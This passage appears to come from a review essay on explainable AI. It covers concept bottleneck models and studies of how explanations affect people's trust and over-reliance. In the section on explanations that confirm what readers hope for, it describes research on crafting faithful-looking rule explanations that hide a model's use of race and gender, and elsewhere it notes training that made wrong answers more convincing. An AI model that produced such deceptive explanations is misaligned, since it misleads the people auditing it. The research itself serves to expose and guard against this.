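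Correcting concepts also improved identification of 200 bird species, though Koh and colleagues call that result optimistic because it assumed that experts never misjudge a concept. They had also given every bird of a species the same concept values, so a "correction" partly told the model what is typical of the right species. In one knee model they trained mainly for accurate grades, the predicted concepts no longer matched their names, and replacing them with the true values slightly increased the error.

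### When corrections should help

With real images, researchers rarely know whether their list of concepts is complete or its labels are right. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by inventing a task in which models sort cartoon robots into two types, Glorps and Drents, defined by a known rule about body parts such as feet and antennae. An ordinary opaque network sorted 88% of the robots correctly. The researchers then changed the concept list, the labels and the accuracy of the simulated person making corrections.

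| Concepts and corrections | Before | Up to one concept corrected | All concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right concepts, perfect corrections | 84.5% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Right concepts, corrections 80% accurate | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.0% |
| Concepts listed from a limited sample, perfect corrections | 77.6% | 83.5% | 85.7% |
| The same limited list, labelled by software, perfect corrections | 71.9% | 60.8% | 53.6% |

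In the columns for corrections, the software applied corrections only to robots whose predicted type seemed likely to change. With the right concepts and perfect corrections, one correction per robot was enough for the model to beat the opaque network. When the person correcting it judged each concept correctly 80% of the time, the model roughly matched the opaque network. Further corrections made it perform worse, presumably because they overwrote values that the encoder had right. This suggests that doctors should correct only the concepts they are sure of.

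The third row shows how an incomplete list of concepts reduces accuracy. The rule depends on whether a robot's feet are pointy or flat, but the list names only the six foot shapes that appeared in the training images. When a robot had a new shape, all six concepts were correctly marked absent, so the model had no information about its feet. Even after every correction, the model sorted only 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others. Three newer designs that let some image information bypass the concepts did not beat the opaque network either.

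When software had labelled the training concepts, replacing the model's concept scores with the correct values made its predictions worse, because the model had come to rely on extra information hidden in those scores. The same contrast appeared with photographs of skin lesions, where corrections raised accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8% when clinicians had labelled the seven concepts, but correcting up to two automatically labelled concepts lowered it from 69.7% to 60.0%.

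How much corrections help depends on which concepts the corrector gets wrong, as well as how many. A small language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, judged about 80% of the robots' concepts correctly, the same as the simulated person, but its corrections recovered only 11% of the possible gain, compared with 42% for the simulated person's. Its mistakes were concentrated on whether a robot had knees, the concept the encoder most often got wrong. Two experts with equal average accuracy could differ in the same way if one of them often misjudges the same concepts as the interpretable model.

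These results show the conditions under which corrections work, but a cartoon task can't show how often those conditions hold in hospitals. The simulated person also never got tired or kept a wrong value because the model had predicted it.

### Choosing, labelling and weighing the concepts

Someone has to decide what the parts are. Rudin accepts that readable models take more work and more domain expertise, but argues that for high-stakes decisions a flawed model would be worse than the extra effort. Concept bottleneck models require a lot of labelling, because a task with ten concepts needs ten extra labels for every training image. Few such datasets exist, and 72 of the 123 papers on these models that Skirzyński and colleagues examined used the same collection of bird photographs. Koh and colleagues point out that needing fewer images can partly offset the labelling work. On knee X-rays,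 one concept model matched an ordinary network with only about a quarter of the training images.

In *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026) reduced the labelling work by extracting 11 concepts from existing radiology reports, using phrase lists that radiologists had compiled. The concept definitions still depended on one radiologist's judgement.

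A concept with a familiar name may also be a poor part to build a model from. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found that concepts are often harder for a network to learn than the category they are meant to explain. For example, one method explained "bathroom" by a toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, but a network could recognise a bathroom more reliably than any of those objects.

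Adding concepts makes a list more complete but harder to read. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 online participants, who were not experts, to pick out the concepts present in images. Participants recognised 72% of the concepts when the list had 8 and 57% when it had 32, and most wanted no more than 32. Rudin says people can hold only about seven things in mind at once, give or take two. Additive models have the same problem. Caruana and colleagues built one with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and showed the six terms that added most to each patient's risk. That works for one patient, but a dangerous term that ranked seventh for every patient would never appear.

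Even when the list of concepts is short and complete, the expert and the model may disagree about what each concept implies. *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning* (2026) reports substantial misalignment between its diagnostic models and clinicians' reasoning about critical symptoms. In a study by Rafferty and colleagues, a radiologist rated how strongly each of six diagnoses is associated with each concept, and a model then learned the same links from data. The model's strongest implausible link was between pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and an "unremarkable" X-ray. When the researchers allowed only the links on the radiologist's list, the model's score for ranking patients rose from 0.763 to 0.797.

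The expert was right in that case, but an edit that looks sensible can also do damage. In the robot task, having knees counts slightly against a robot being a Glorp. Skirzyński and colleagues imagined a practitioner who forbids this negative weight because both types of robot can have knees and the encoder can't detect them. The edit made the model more accurate before corrections, so someone running an ordinary check would have approved it. But correcting concepts then improved the model by only 1 to 2 percentage points, instead of about 8.

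Correcting one case at a time can't resolve this kind of disagreement, because the model will weigh the concept the same way for the next patient. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) have the expert remove unwanted concepts, such as a beach behind a seabird, and then retrain the model to do without them. Deleting the concept alone may not be enough, since other concepts can carry the same information. On image sets with known misleading patterns, their method improved accuracy by up to 26% for the group of images on which the model did worst. The expert still has to recognise which concepts are misleading, and a concept's name may not reveal this. In the pneumonia data, the misleading concept was a real medical condition.

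## The case that fluent explanations win undeserved agreement

Rudin objects that added explanations may be wrong about the model. Other critics worry that readers may accept advice because it comes with a reason, even a poor one. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 participants. Participants were more likely to accept a model's recommendation when it came with an explanation, even if the recommendation was wrong.

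Critics have four accounts of why fluent explanations win undeserved agreement. Readers may treat any reason as a sign of competence, mistake easy reading for truth, think they understand a mechanism better than they do, or look for confirmation of advice they have already seen. The difference matters because plainer wording, for example, would not help readers who are impressed by any reason, and it could further mislead those who mistake easy reading for truth.

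### Reasons without content

In 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues published an experiment in which a researcher asked people at a library copier to let her go first. When she had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason and 94% agreed if she said she was in a rush. But 93% also agreed when she said "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a copier.

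*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tried the same idea with a mock-up of a diet app. Its 30 participants, all with a background in IT, planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and liked salad least of all foods. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. One group saw no explanations, another saw real ones that described the calculation and the system's certainty, and the third saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

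| Participants, out of 10 in each group | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |

Eiband and colleagues had ten people per group and did not test these results statistically. The empty explanations also made one substantial claim, that the user would "reach the best result with the recommendation". The group without explanations did not see this claim, and all four people who chose the salad after empty explanations said they wanted the best result for the mother. The claim may have persuaded them more than the empty "because" did.

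In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) ran a larger experiment in which they hid a fault from participants. They asked 160 people online to rate AI systems that answer questions about pictures. Half saw only the answers, and the other half also saw written explanations. For some questions, the researchers removed the colour from the picture before the system processed it, but participants still saw it in colour. The researchers chose questions that the system then got wrong. If the explanations had exposed the fault, people who read them should have given the system lower ratings for its ability to recognise colours.

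The explanations raised participants' ratings of the systems rather than lowering them. On a scale from 1 to 5, average ratings for recognising colours were between 1.69 and 1.84 without explanations and between 1.93 and 2.36 with them, depending on the system and the set of pictures. Ratings for shapes, materials and overall competence rose too. The explanations concealed the fault because the systems guessed at colours. One explanation mentioned a "large yellow shiny cylinder" in a picture that the system had processed in grey. All these ratings were still low, because participants could see that the answers were wrong.

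Other experiments suggest that a reason has to look reasonable to have this effect. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues found that people who saw bogus explanations for an AI system's predictions about which Eurovision songs were winners were less likely to follow the AI than people who saw no explanation. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people who saw weak explanations of image classifications underestimated the system's accuracy.

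Even sound explanations don't reliably raise trust. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) found that trust rose with explanations given as rules, charts or prose. But *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) found that full explanations of how a software agent chooses its actions lowered trust in a trustworthy system compared with none, possibly because they were too long or complex. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), adding an explanation lowered trust in a very accurate classifier and made no difference to trust in a very poor one. The copier effect is therefore a poor general guide to AI explanations. Readers do penalise reasons that look bad to them, so the greater worry is flawed reasons that seem convincing.

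### Longer answers and easier reading

Language models write smoothly whether or not they are right, so the most obvious charge against them is that people mistake easy reading for truth. This charge also has the least direct evidence. The closest experiment, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), varied the length of explanations and how confident they sounded, but not how easy they were to read.

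The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. These models are now old, but the experiment was mainly about the readers. In one part, 122 people saw the explanations the models wrote by default. In the other, 179 people saw explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long justification, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one 34.

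Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers with no justification. The long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this as the probability that a person gives a higher confidence rating to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of confidence.

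People may treat reasons as a sign of competence and assume that a longer explanation contains more of them. This fits the result better than the idea that ease of reading persuades people, since longer explanations take more effort to read. Most participants also knew too little about the academic subjects to judge the content. Participants who saw GPT-3.5's answers got 51% of the questions right themselves, while the model got 52% right.

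The experiment also gives some hope for explanations in words, because the models' internal confidence contained useful information that their explanations did not convey. This confidence, meaning the probability the models assigned to their own answers, separated right answers from wrong ones with scores of about 0.75 to 0.78, while people reading the default explanations scored about 0.6. When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the cases in which the stated confidence matched the internal confidence, people's estimates were more accurate and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This was a reanalysis of existing ratings, but it suggests that saying "I am not sure" when internal confidence is low can help readers more than adding further justification.

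### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often believe they know how a zip or a bicycle works until someone asks them to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002, after finding that people rated their own understanding lower once they had tried to explain something. The effect is stronger for mechanisms than for facts or procedures. Someone asked for the capital of France knows when they have answered, but it is hard to tell when you have fully explained how a bicycle works. People who can name a system's parts also tend to assume they know how the parts work together.

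Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in users of explainable AI. They observed 40 people without technical training, then repeated the study online with 107 crowd workers. Participants played private lenders and studied a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. Shading showed how much each feature had contributed to a prediction, according to SHAP. The shading explained one prediction at a time, so participants had to work out the model's general behavior themselves. They felt they understood the model less well after the researchers examined their understanding. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), they also did poorly at predicting the model's decisions in new cases.

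The model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, so the effect of one feature can depend on the others. A lender who sees in the table that a bad credit history raised the risk for several applicants can easily miss this and conclude that she knows how the model treats credit history. She may discover her mistake only when she applies that conclusion to a new applicant.

People overrate their understanding of zips even when nobody has explained zips to them, so critics who cite the illusion as though explanations caused it are mistaken. To fault AI explanations, critics need evidence that they increase the feeling of understanding more than understanding itself. In the diet app study, eight of the ten people who read empty explanations felt they had understood the algorithm, which is a small hint of this effect. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*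 reports that Babic and colleagues call this false sense of understanding "ersatz understanding". *Irresponsible Counselors* argues that a chatbot's neat chains of reasons make people less likely to check elsewhere because the matter already feels clear, but it offers no experiment of its own to support this.

### Explanations that confirm what readers hope for

Readers may also accept an explanation because it matches what they already think a good model should do. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built an explanation to exploit this in *How do I fool you?*. They recruited 47 law students who knew something about bail decisions and asked which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use to predict whether the person would flee or commit another crime. Everyone ruled out race and gender. The most popular choices were previous jail time and failures to appear in court.

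The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but ignored the two facts the students most wanted it to use. The model was a set of readable if-then rules, so the students could judge it directly. The researchers also wrote three explanations of the model as if-then rules, each of which matched its predictions in at least 97% of cases. Forty-one of the students saw either the model or one of the explanations and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

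| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Second explanation | No | No | 70% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

As with the COMPAS scores, correlated inputs made this possible. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can even match a model perfectly while naming a different input. Suppose that two inputs always have the same value, and that the model $B$ uses one while the explanation $E$ uses the other:

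$$B(x_1, x_2) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_2 \geq 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad E(x_1, x_2) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_1 \geq 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad x_1 = x_2$$

The explanation gives the right output every time. But if the law forbids using $x_2$ and allows $x_1$, the explanation hides what the reader needs to know, which is that the model uses $x_2$.

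With about ten students per group, the exact percentages are imprecise, but the gap between 9% and 88% is too large to dismiss. The gap is weaker evidence that the students' thinking was biased. They almost always rejected the model when the rules included race and gender, and it is reasonable to trust a model more when there is good reason to believe it ignores race. The students read the rules critically, but they were misled because the rules left out the model's use of race and gender, even when they were warned that the explanations showed only correlations.

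The remaining six students could ask for different views of the same model, such as how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. Six people are too few to settle much, but this is the best evidence in the experiment for conversation, and Lakkaraju went on to argue for dialogue with models. The result depended on software that answered from the model's actual behaviour, and on students who already knew to ask about race.

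None of this tests whether people look for confirmation of advice they have just received. One way to test this is to give some readers arguments against the advice as well as for it.

### When readers cannot solve the problem themselves

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati made this comparison in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (May 2026). They recruited high-school graduates to judge an AI system's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. The clinicians in Kayser and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, by contrast, could examine the image themselves. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

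The answers came from DeepSeek R1, which writes out a long reasoning trace before it answers. Participants were in five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer, and each of the other four also saw the full trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it.

| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
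|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, the full trace made people much more likely to accept right answers and no more likely to accept wrong ones, and it tied for the best overall accuracy. Only the one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers, by about four percentage points. Their own measure of false trust, in the last column, was worst for people who saw no explanation. These figures support a milder conclusion than the one they draw, which is that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments on both sides help them tell the difference.

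People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments both for and against, as we would expect if one-sided explanations persuade partly by showing readers only supporting arguments. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance alone could easily produce a seven-point gap. Even when they saw both sides, people accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

Participants' helpfulness ratings are better evidence for the critics. After each problem, participants rated whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The one-sided argument scored highest, with 83% of responses calling it helpful, although it had played no part in producing the answer. A different model had written it afterwards to defend an answer it was given. The full trace, which DeepSeek R1 had produced on the way to its answer, scored lowest at 56.5%.

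When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so a confusing trace may have been a useful warning. If so, polishing explanations until every user finds them helpful could remove one of the few signs of error that users can see.

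### Validation instead of explanation

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argue that doctors should not rely on explanations of single cases, because a doctor often can't tell whether such an explanation is sensible and falls back on intuition. They argue instead for rigorous validation, which means testing how well a system performs on many patients, including patients at other hospitals. They accept that explanations can help people study a model's behaviour in general.

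In a 2020 talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi said that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because it was trained on data from a different population. She recommended using explanations in audits, where specialists look for bias and other flaws. She had also found that experts rated advice as less reliable when they believed it came from AI, but the advice influenced their decisions just as much, so telling doctors to be sceptical may not be enough.

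Doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. *To explain or not to explain?* sets out a similar view, that health professionals care more about whether information comes from a trustworthy source than about exactly how the source produced it.

The main reply is that validation results for a group don't show whether the prediction for one patient is right. Suppose a sepsis model is right for 90% of patients in a good trial. The doctor knows that about one prediction in ten will be wrong, but not whether this patient's is one of them. Separate results for older patients or transplant patients would help, but no trial will have a category for patients whose blood samples the laboratory mixed up. If the doctor can see that the prediction for such a patient rests mainly on the blood result, she has a reason to repeat the test.

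In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue for explanations with the example of a doctor who distrusts a prediction because the model treated laboratory results she finds worrying as harmless. They think medicine doesn't have to choose between validation and explanation, since every medical system needs thorough testing anyway. Trials are also slow and expensive, often recruit unrepresentative patients and can quickly go out of date. Explanations could help researchers discard implausible models before a trial begins. The pneumonia model from the 1990s supports this point, because its dangerous rule about asthma would have looked accurate when tested on the hospitals' own records.

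The reply works only if the explanation describes the model correctly and the doctor can compare it with something she knows. Cinà and colleagues accept that this is much easier with health records, where a blood glucose value has a clear meaning, than with images, where a highlighted kidney does not show what the model recognised there. A system trained to imitate radiologists could write a sentence naming the kidney whatever the model had responded to, so the sentence would seem convincing even if it was wrong about the model.

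## The case that explanations help only when they can be checked

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that when someone has to accept or reject a single answer, an explanation improves the decision only if it lets the person check the answer with less effort than solving the problem would take. They consider it largely irrelevant whether the explanation describes the model's computation correctly. For example, a sentence that names a kidney may be wrong about what the model recognised, but it can still lead a doctor to look at the kidney.

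### Checking an answer without solving the problem

Fok and Weld's main example is an AI system that labels a maze as solvable. Without an explanation, the user has to trust the system or solve the maze. If the system draws its route, the user can check whether the line crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to problems such as colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no connected points match. Finding a solution can take a computer a very long time, but checking a proposed one is quick.

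Easy checking can make even a poor AI system useful. Suppose that a person working alone is right in a share $h$ of cases, the AI is right in a share $a$, and the explanation always reveals whether the AI is right. The person accepts the AI's right answers and solves the remaining cases alone, so if those cases are no harder than the others:

$$\text{joint accuracy} = a + (1-a)\,h$$

Someone who is right 80% of the time would reach 82% with an AI that is right only 10% of the time, and 94% with an AI that is right 70% of the time.

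The same kind of explanation can let readers check an AI's answer to one question but not to another. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, and the AI highlights the words "born in Ulm" in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer from those words alone. If the AI says that a film review is positive and highlights some praise for the special effects, the reader still doesn't know whether the review ends by calling the film terrible. To find out, they have to read the whole review, as they would have done without the AI.

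Fok and Weld think most explanations resemble the highlighted praise. They collected 29 comparisons from earlier studies, covering tasks such as predicting reoffending, spotting fake reviews and treating sepsis. In 21 of them, people with AI explanations did not outperform both the AI alone and people alone. In three more they did, but so did people who saw only the AI's answers and its confidence. Fok and Weld judged that the explanation allowed checking only in the other five, and in all five, people with explanations outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. They made these judgements after the results were published, so the perfect match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

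Many explanations can expose a mistake but can't confirm a right answer. If a proposed route goes through a wall, that route is wrong, but another may exist. Similarly, when a lung-cancer model highlights something outside the lung, the explanation is bad, but the diagnosis may still be correct. The doctor then has to make the diagnosis herself, so the explanation saves her no time. Wrong predictions also often come with plausible explanations, which don't alert her to the mistake.

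The clinician who reads that an X-ray shows pneumonia because of an opacity at the base of the right lung can only partly check the diagnosis. She can quickly see whether the opacity is there, especially if the system also marks the place, a combination that Kayser and colleagues tested. But collapsed lung tissue can look similar, and the sentence doesn't help her rule it out. Fok and Weld suggest a remedy in another maze example. If the question is which of three exits is closest, drawing the route to one exit gives little evidence that it is the closest, but drawing the shortest route to each would let the user compare them. A sentence about each plausible diagnosis might likewise help the clinician compare them.

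Some answers cannot be checked in advance. Two loan applicants may have identical records, yet one repays and the other defaults. If every acceptance of wrong advice counts as over-reliance, then a lender who follows an AI's advice to approve both has over-relied on it in the second case, although nothing distinguished the two applicants beforehand. Fok and Weld would instead call reliance appropriate when the AI is more likely than the person to be right, given what the person could know at the time.

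They disagree with Rudin only about explanations of single decisions. She wants explanations to be faithful, but they reply that an unfaithful explanation is good enough if it lets the reader confirm the answer, and that a faithful one, such as a long list of a model's numerical weights, may be impossible to use. They accept that faithful explanations may be better for debugging and audits, where experts would look for systematic faults.

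### What checking costs

Even when people can check an AI's answer, they may decide, perhaps without being aware of it, that checking isn't worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), describes over-reliance as the result of this choice. People can solve the task themselves, check the AI's answer or accept it unchecked. Accepting it takes almost no effort but risks a mistake. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance when it makes checking much easier than solving the task, which it cannot do if the task is already easy.

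The researchers tested this using mazes with four possible exits, only one of them reachable. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. When it was wrong, its explanation showed a path through a wall, so anyone who followed the path carefully could catch the mistake. Among 340 online participants, highlighting the path on the maze reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no clear difference in small and medium ones.

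Another 170 people received the same paths in words, such as "left, up, right, up", printed beside the maze. To check these directions, they had to match each word to a move without losing their place in the text or the maze, whereas with a highlighted path they could have seen where the line crossed a wall. The statistical model estimated that over-reliance was higher with the written directions by about 1.63 for both medium and large mazes (95% intervals of 0.56 to 2.78 and 0.69 to 2.57). These estimates are not percentage points, but their size suggests they are log-odds, which would make the odds of following a wrong suggestion about five times as high with text as with highlights.

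Yet people with written directions over-relied no more than people who saw no explanation. The first group apparently didn't use the directions, whereas critics of fluent text worry about explanations that people read and believe. A list of moves is not very persuasive, so the experiment is better evidence about the effort of checking than about the danger of fluent prose.

Other versions of the experiment support the idea that people weigh effort against reward. When the highlighted path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong suggestion. Over-reliance also fell when each correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one. When participants could trade pay for help, they gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted path than for a written one.

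Vasconcelos and colleagues first tried to show the effect with questions about Wikipedia articles. They stopped those studies early because the effect did not look large, and concluded that the task was too easy, since people could skim five paragraphs for the relevant words. Explanations may therefore help only with problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, and few expert decisions are as clear-cut as solving a maze.

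### Arguments in words and puzzles in pictures

Written directions are an awkward way to check a picture, but when a problem is written in words, the reader can compare each step of an explanation directly with the text. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested both kinds of problem with university students with science and engineering backgrounds.

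The verbal problems were ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. ChatGPT-5 answered six correctly and four incorrectly. One group of 20 students saw only its answer, and three other groups of 20 each saw the answer with a different addition. All 80 students earned money for each correct answer. In the table, "recovery" means rejecting the AI's wrong answer and choosing the right one.

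| Shown with the AI's answer | Right overall | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Explanation by the language model | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The language model's explanations helped students follow the AI's right answers and correct its wrong ones, and only students who saw these explanations did better than the AI, which was right 60% of the time. This is one of the strongest results in favour of written explanations, although students still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes. The gain in accuracy is more certain than the gain in correcting mistakes. Each group made only 80 decisions about wrong answers, and students corrected 38 with the model's explanations and 22 without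 any. Cohen and colleagues also report exactly the same test statistic for correcting mistakes as for accuracy, which looks like a copying error, and they compare pairs of groups only for accuracy.

The visual puzzles showed a grid of shapes with one panel missing and eight candidates to fill it. Students working alone got 24.6% right. With an AI that was again right 60% of the time, four groups of 20 got between 53.5% and 60.5%, and no addition to the AI's answer made a significant difference. The advantage seen on the LSAT questions did not appear. Students who read a language model's explanations agreed with 84.2% of right answers but recovered from only 16.2% of wrong ones, the lowest rate of any group. Those who saw probabilities recovered from 37.5%. The differences in recovery narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), so the experiment doesn't establish that explanations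 made recovery worse.

In a smaller experiment with the same kind of puzzle, 27 students answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation in words or as a heat map. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but barely changed their confidence. The explanation then raised their confidence, while their accuracy stayed about the same at 48.8%.

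A simple rule did better on the puzzles than any group of students. The rule was to accept the AI's first choice if its probability was more than ten percentage points above that of the second choice, and otherwise to keep the student's answer. It would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5% among the students who had seen probabilities. The gain came from accepting the AI's answer more often when it was right, although the rule produced slightly fewer correct answers than the students had when the AI was wrong.

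Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems because students can compare the two without translating words into shapes. But the explanations also differed in other ways. For the puzzles, the researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to explain the best choice. For the LSAT questions, they asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two about each of the four options and showed students the unedited output. Explaining every option may have helped as much as using verbal explanations for verbal problems. An experiment that gave students explanations of only the chosen LSAT answer could separate these two effects.

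### Measuring whether a justification exposes errors

If checking is what matters, developers need a way to score explanations for it. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure called error verifiability. Raters judge whether an AI's answers are right, first from the answers alone and then with the written justifications. Zhu and colleagues sort the answers into four groups, according to whether each answer was right and whether the judgement without a justification was correct. They then calculate the share of correct judgements with the justification in each group, and average the four shares:

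$$v_{\text{bal}} = \frac{1}{4}\left(v_{\text{FP}} + v_{\text{TN}} + v_{\text{FN}} + v_{\text{TP}}\right)$$

Here FP marks wrong answers that seemed right without a justification, TN wrong answers that seemed wrong, FN right answers that seemed wrong, and TP right answers that seemed right. A rater who accepts every answer scores 1 on FN and TP and 0 on FP and TN, for an average of 0.5. If the AI were right 90% of the time, the same rater's ordinary accuracy would be 90%.

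The main finding is that more accurate models do not write justifications that are easier to check. Training raised one small model's accuracy on school arithmetic by 56 percentage points but hardly changed its verifiability. After training on examples, the justifications exposed about 72% of the errors that raters would otherwise have missed ($v_{\text{FP}} = 0.717$). Further training on which answers people prefer reduced this to 60%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that this training made wrong answers sound more convincing, which fits Palod and colleagues' finding that people made worse judgments when they found a reasoning trace helpful.

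In a comparison of seven models, all now more than a year old, the most accurate tended to be among the least verifiable. Verifiability dropped mainly for their wrong answers. This may be partly because strong models fail mostly on hard questions, where any mistake is harder to spot.

Most of these scores come from language models. To check them, the researchers had 19 undergraduates judge answers to competition mathematics problems, and the models' ratings agreed moderately well with the students'. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw a justification, so the justifications did not help people who could already check the mathematics.

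The two methods that improved verifiability both brought in new information. For mathematics, the model compared its solution with other attempts at the same problem and rewrote its justification to show where they conflicted. For factual questions, it used the results of an outside fact-check. Rewording the justifications did not improve verifiability, and neither did adding statements of confidence that matched how likely the answers were to be right. The result for confidence is less encouraging than the reanalysis by Steyvers and colleagues suggested.

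### Sources and contradictions

The simplest way to bring in outside information is to link to it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people eight difficult questions each, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. Each question had two possible answers, and a fictional AI called Theta answered half of the questions correctly. Participants saw Theta's answer alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both.

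| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Sources alone reduced over-reliance by ten percentage points, while justified reliance if anything rose slightly. Explanations increased both kinds of reliance. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the reduction in over-reliance, so people were almost as likely to accept wrong answers as those who saw neither. People often accepted wrong answers in all conditions, partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a trial run had answered correctly.

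The effect of sources might have been larger if more people had opened them, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for those who saw links but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so some of this gap may exist because more careful people were more likely to do so. The links were also unusually good, since the researchers checked that all of them were real and relevant, while commercial systems sometimes cite pages that don't support their claims.

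Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. Participants said they would ask one about 71% of Theta's right answers when they saw no explanation or sources, and about 28% when they saw an explanation. The figures for wrong answers were similar. The case for conversation depends on people asking such questions, and a satisfying first answer may stop them.

Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave the populations of Brazil and South America as about 213 million and 430 million, which makes the share about half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Contradictions seem to reduce over-reliance, but only three explanations contained one, and those three questions may have differed in other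 ways. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted itself, so the experiment did not test whether contradictions would also lead people to reject right answers. Nothing on the screen pointed out the contradictions, and software that highlighted them might help more readers, particularly in specialist text, where they are harder to notice.

### Passages instead of explanations

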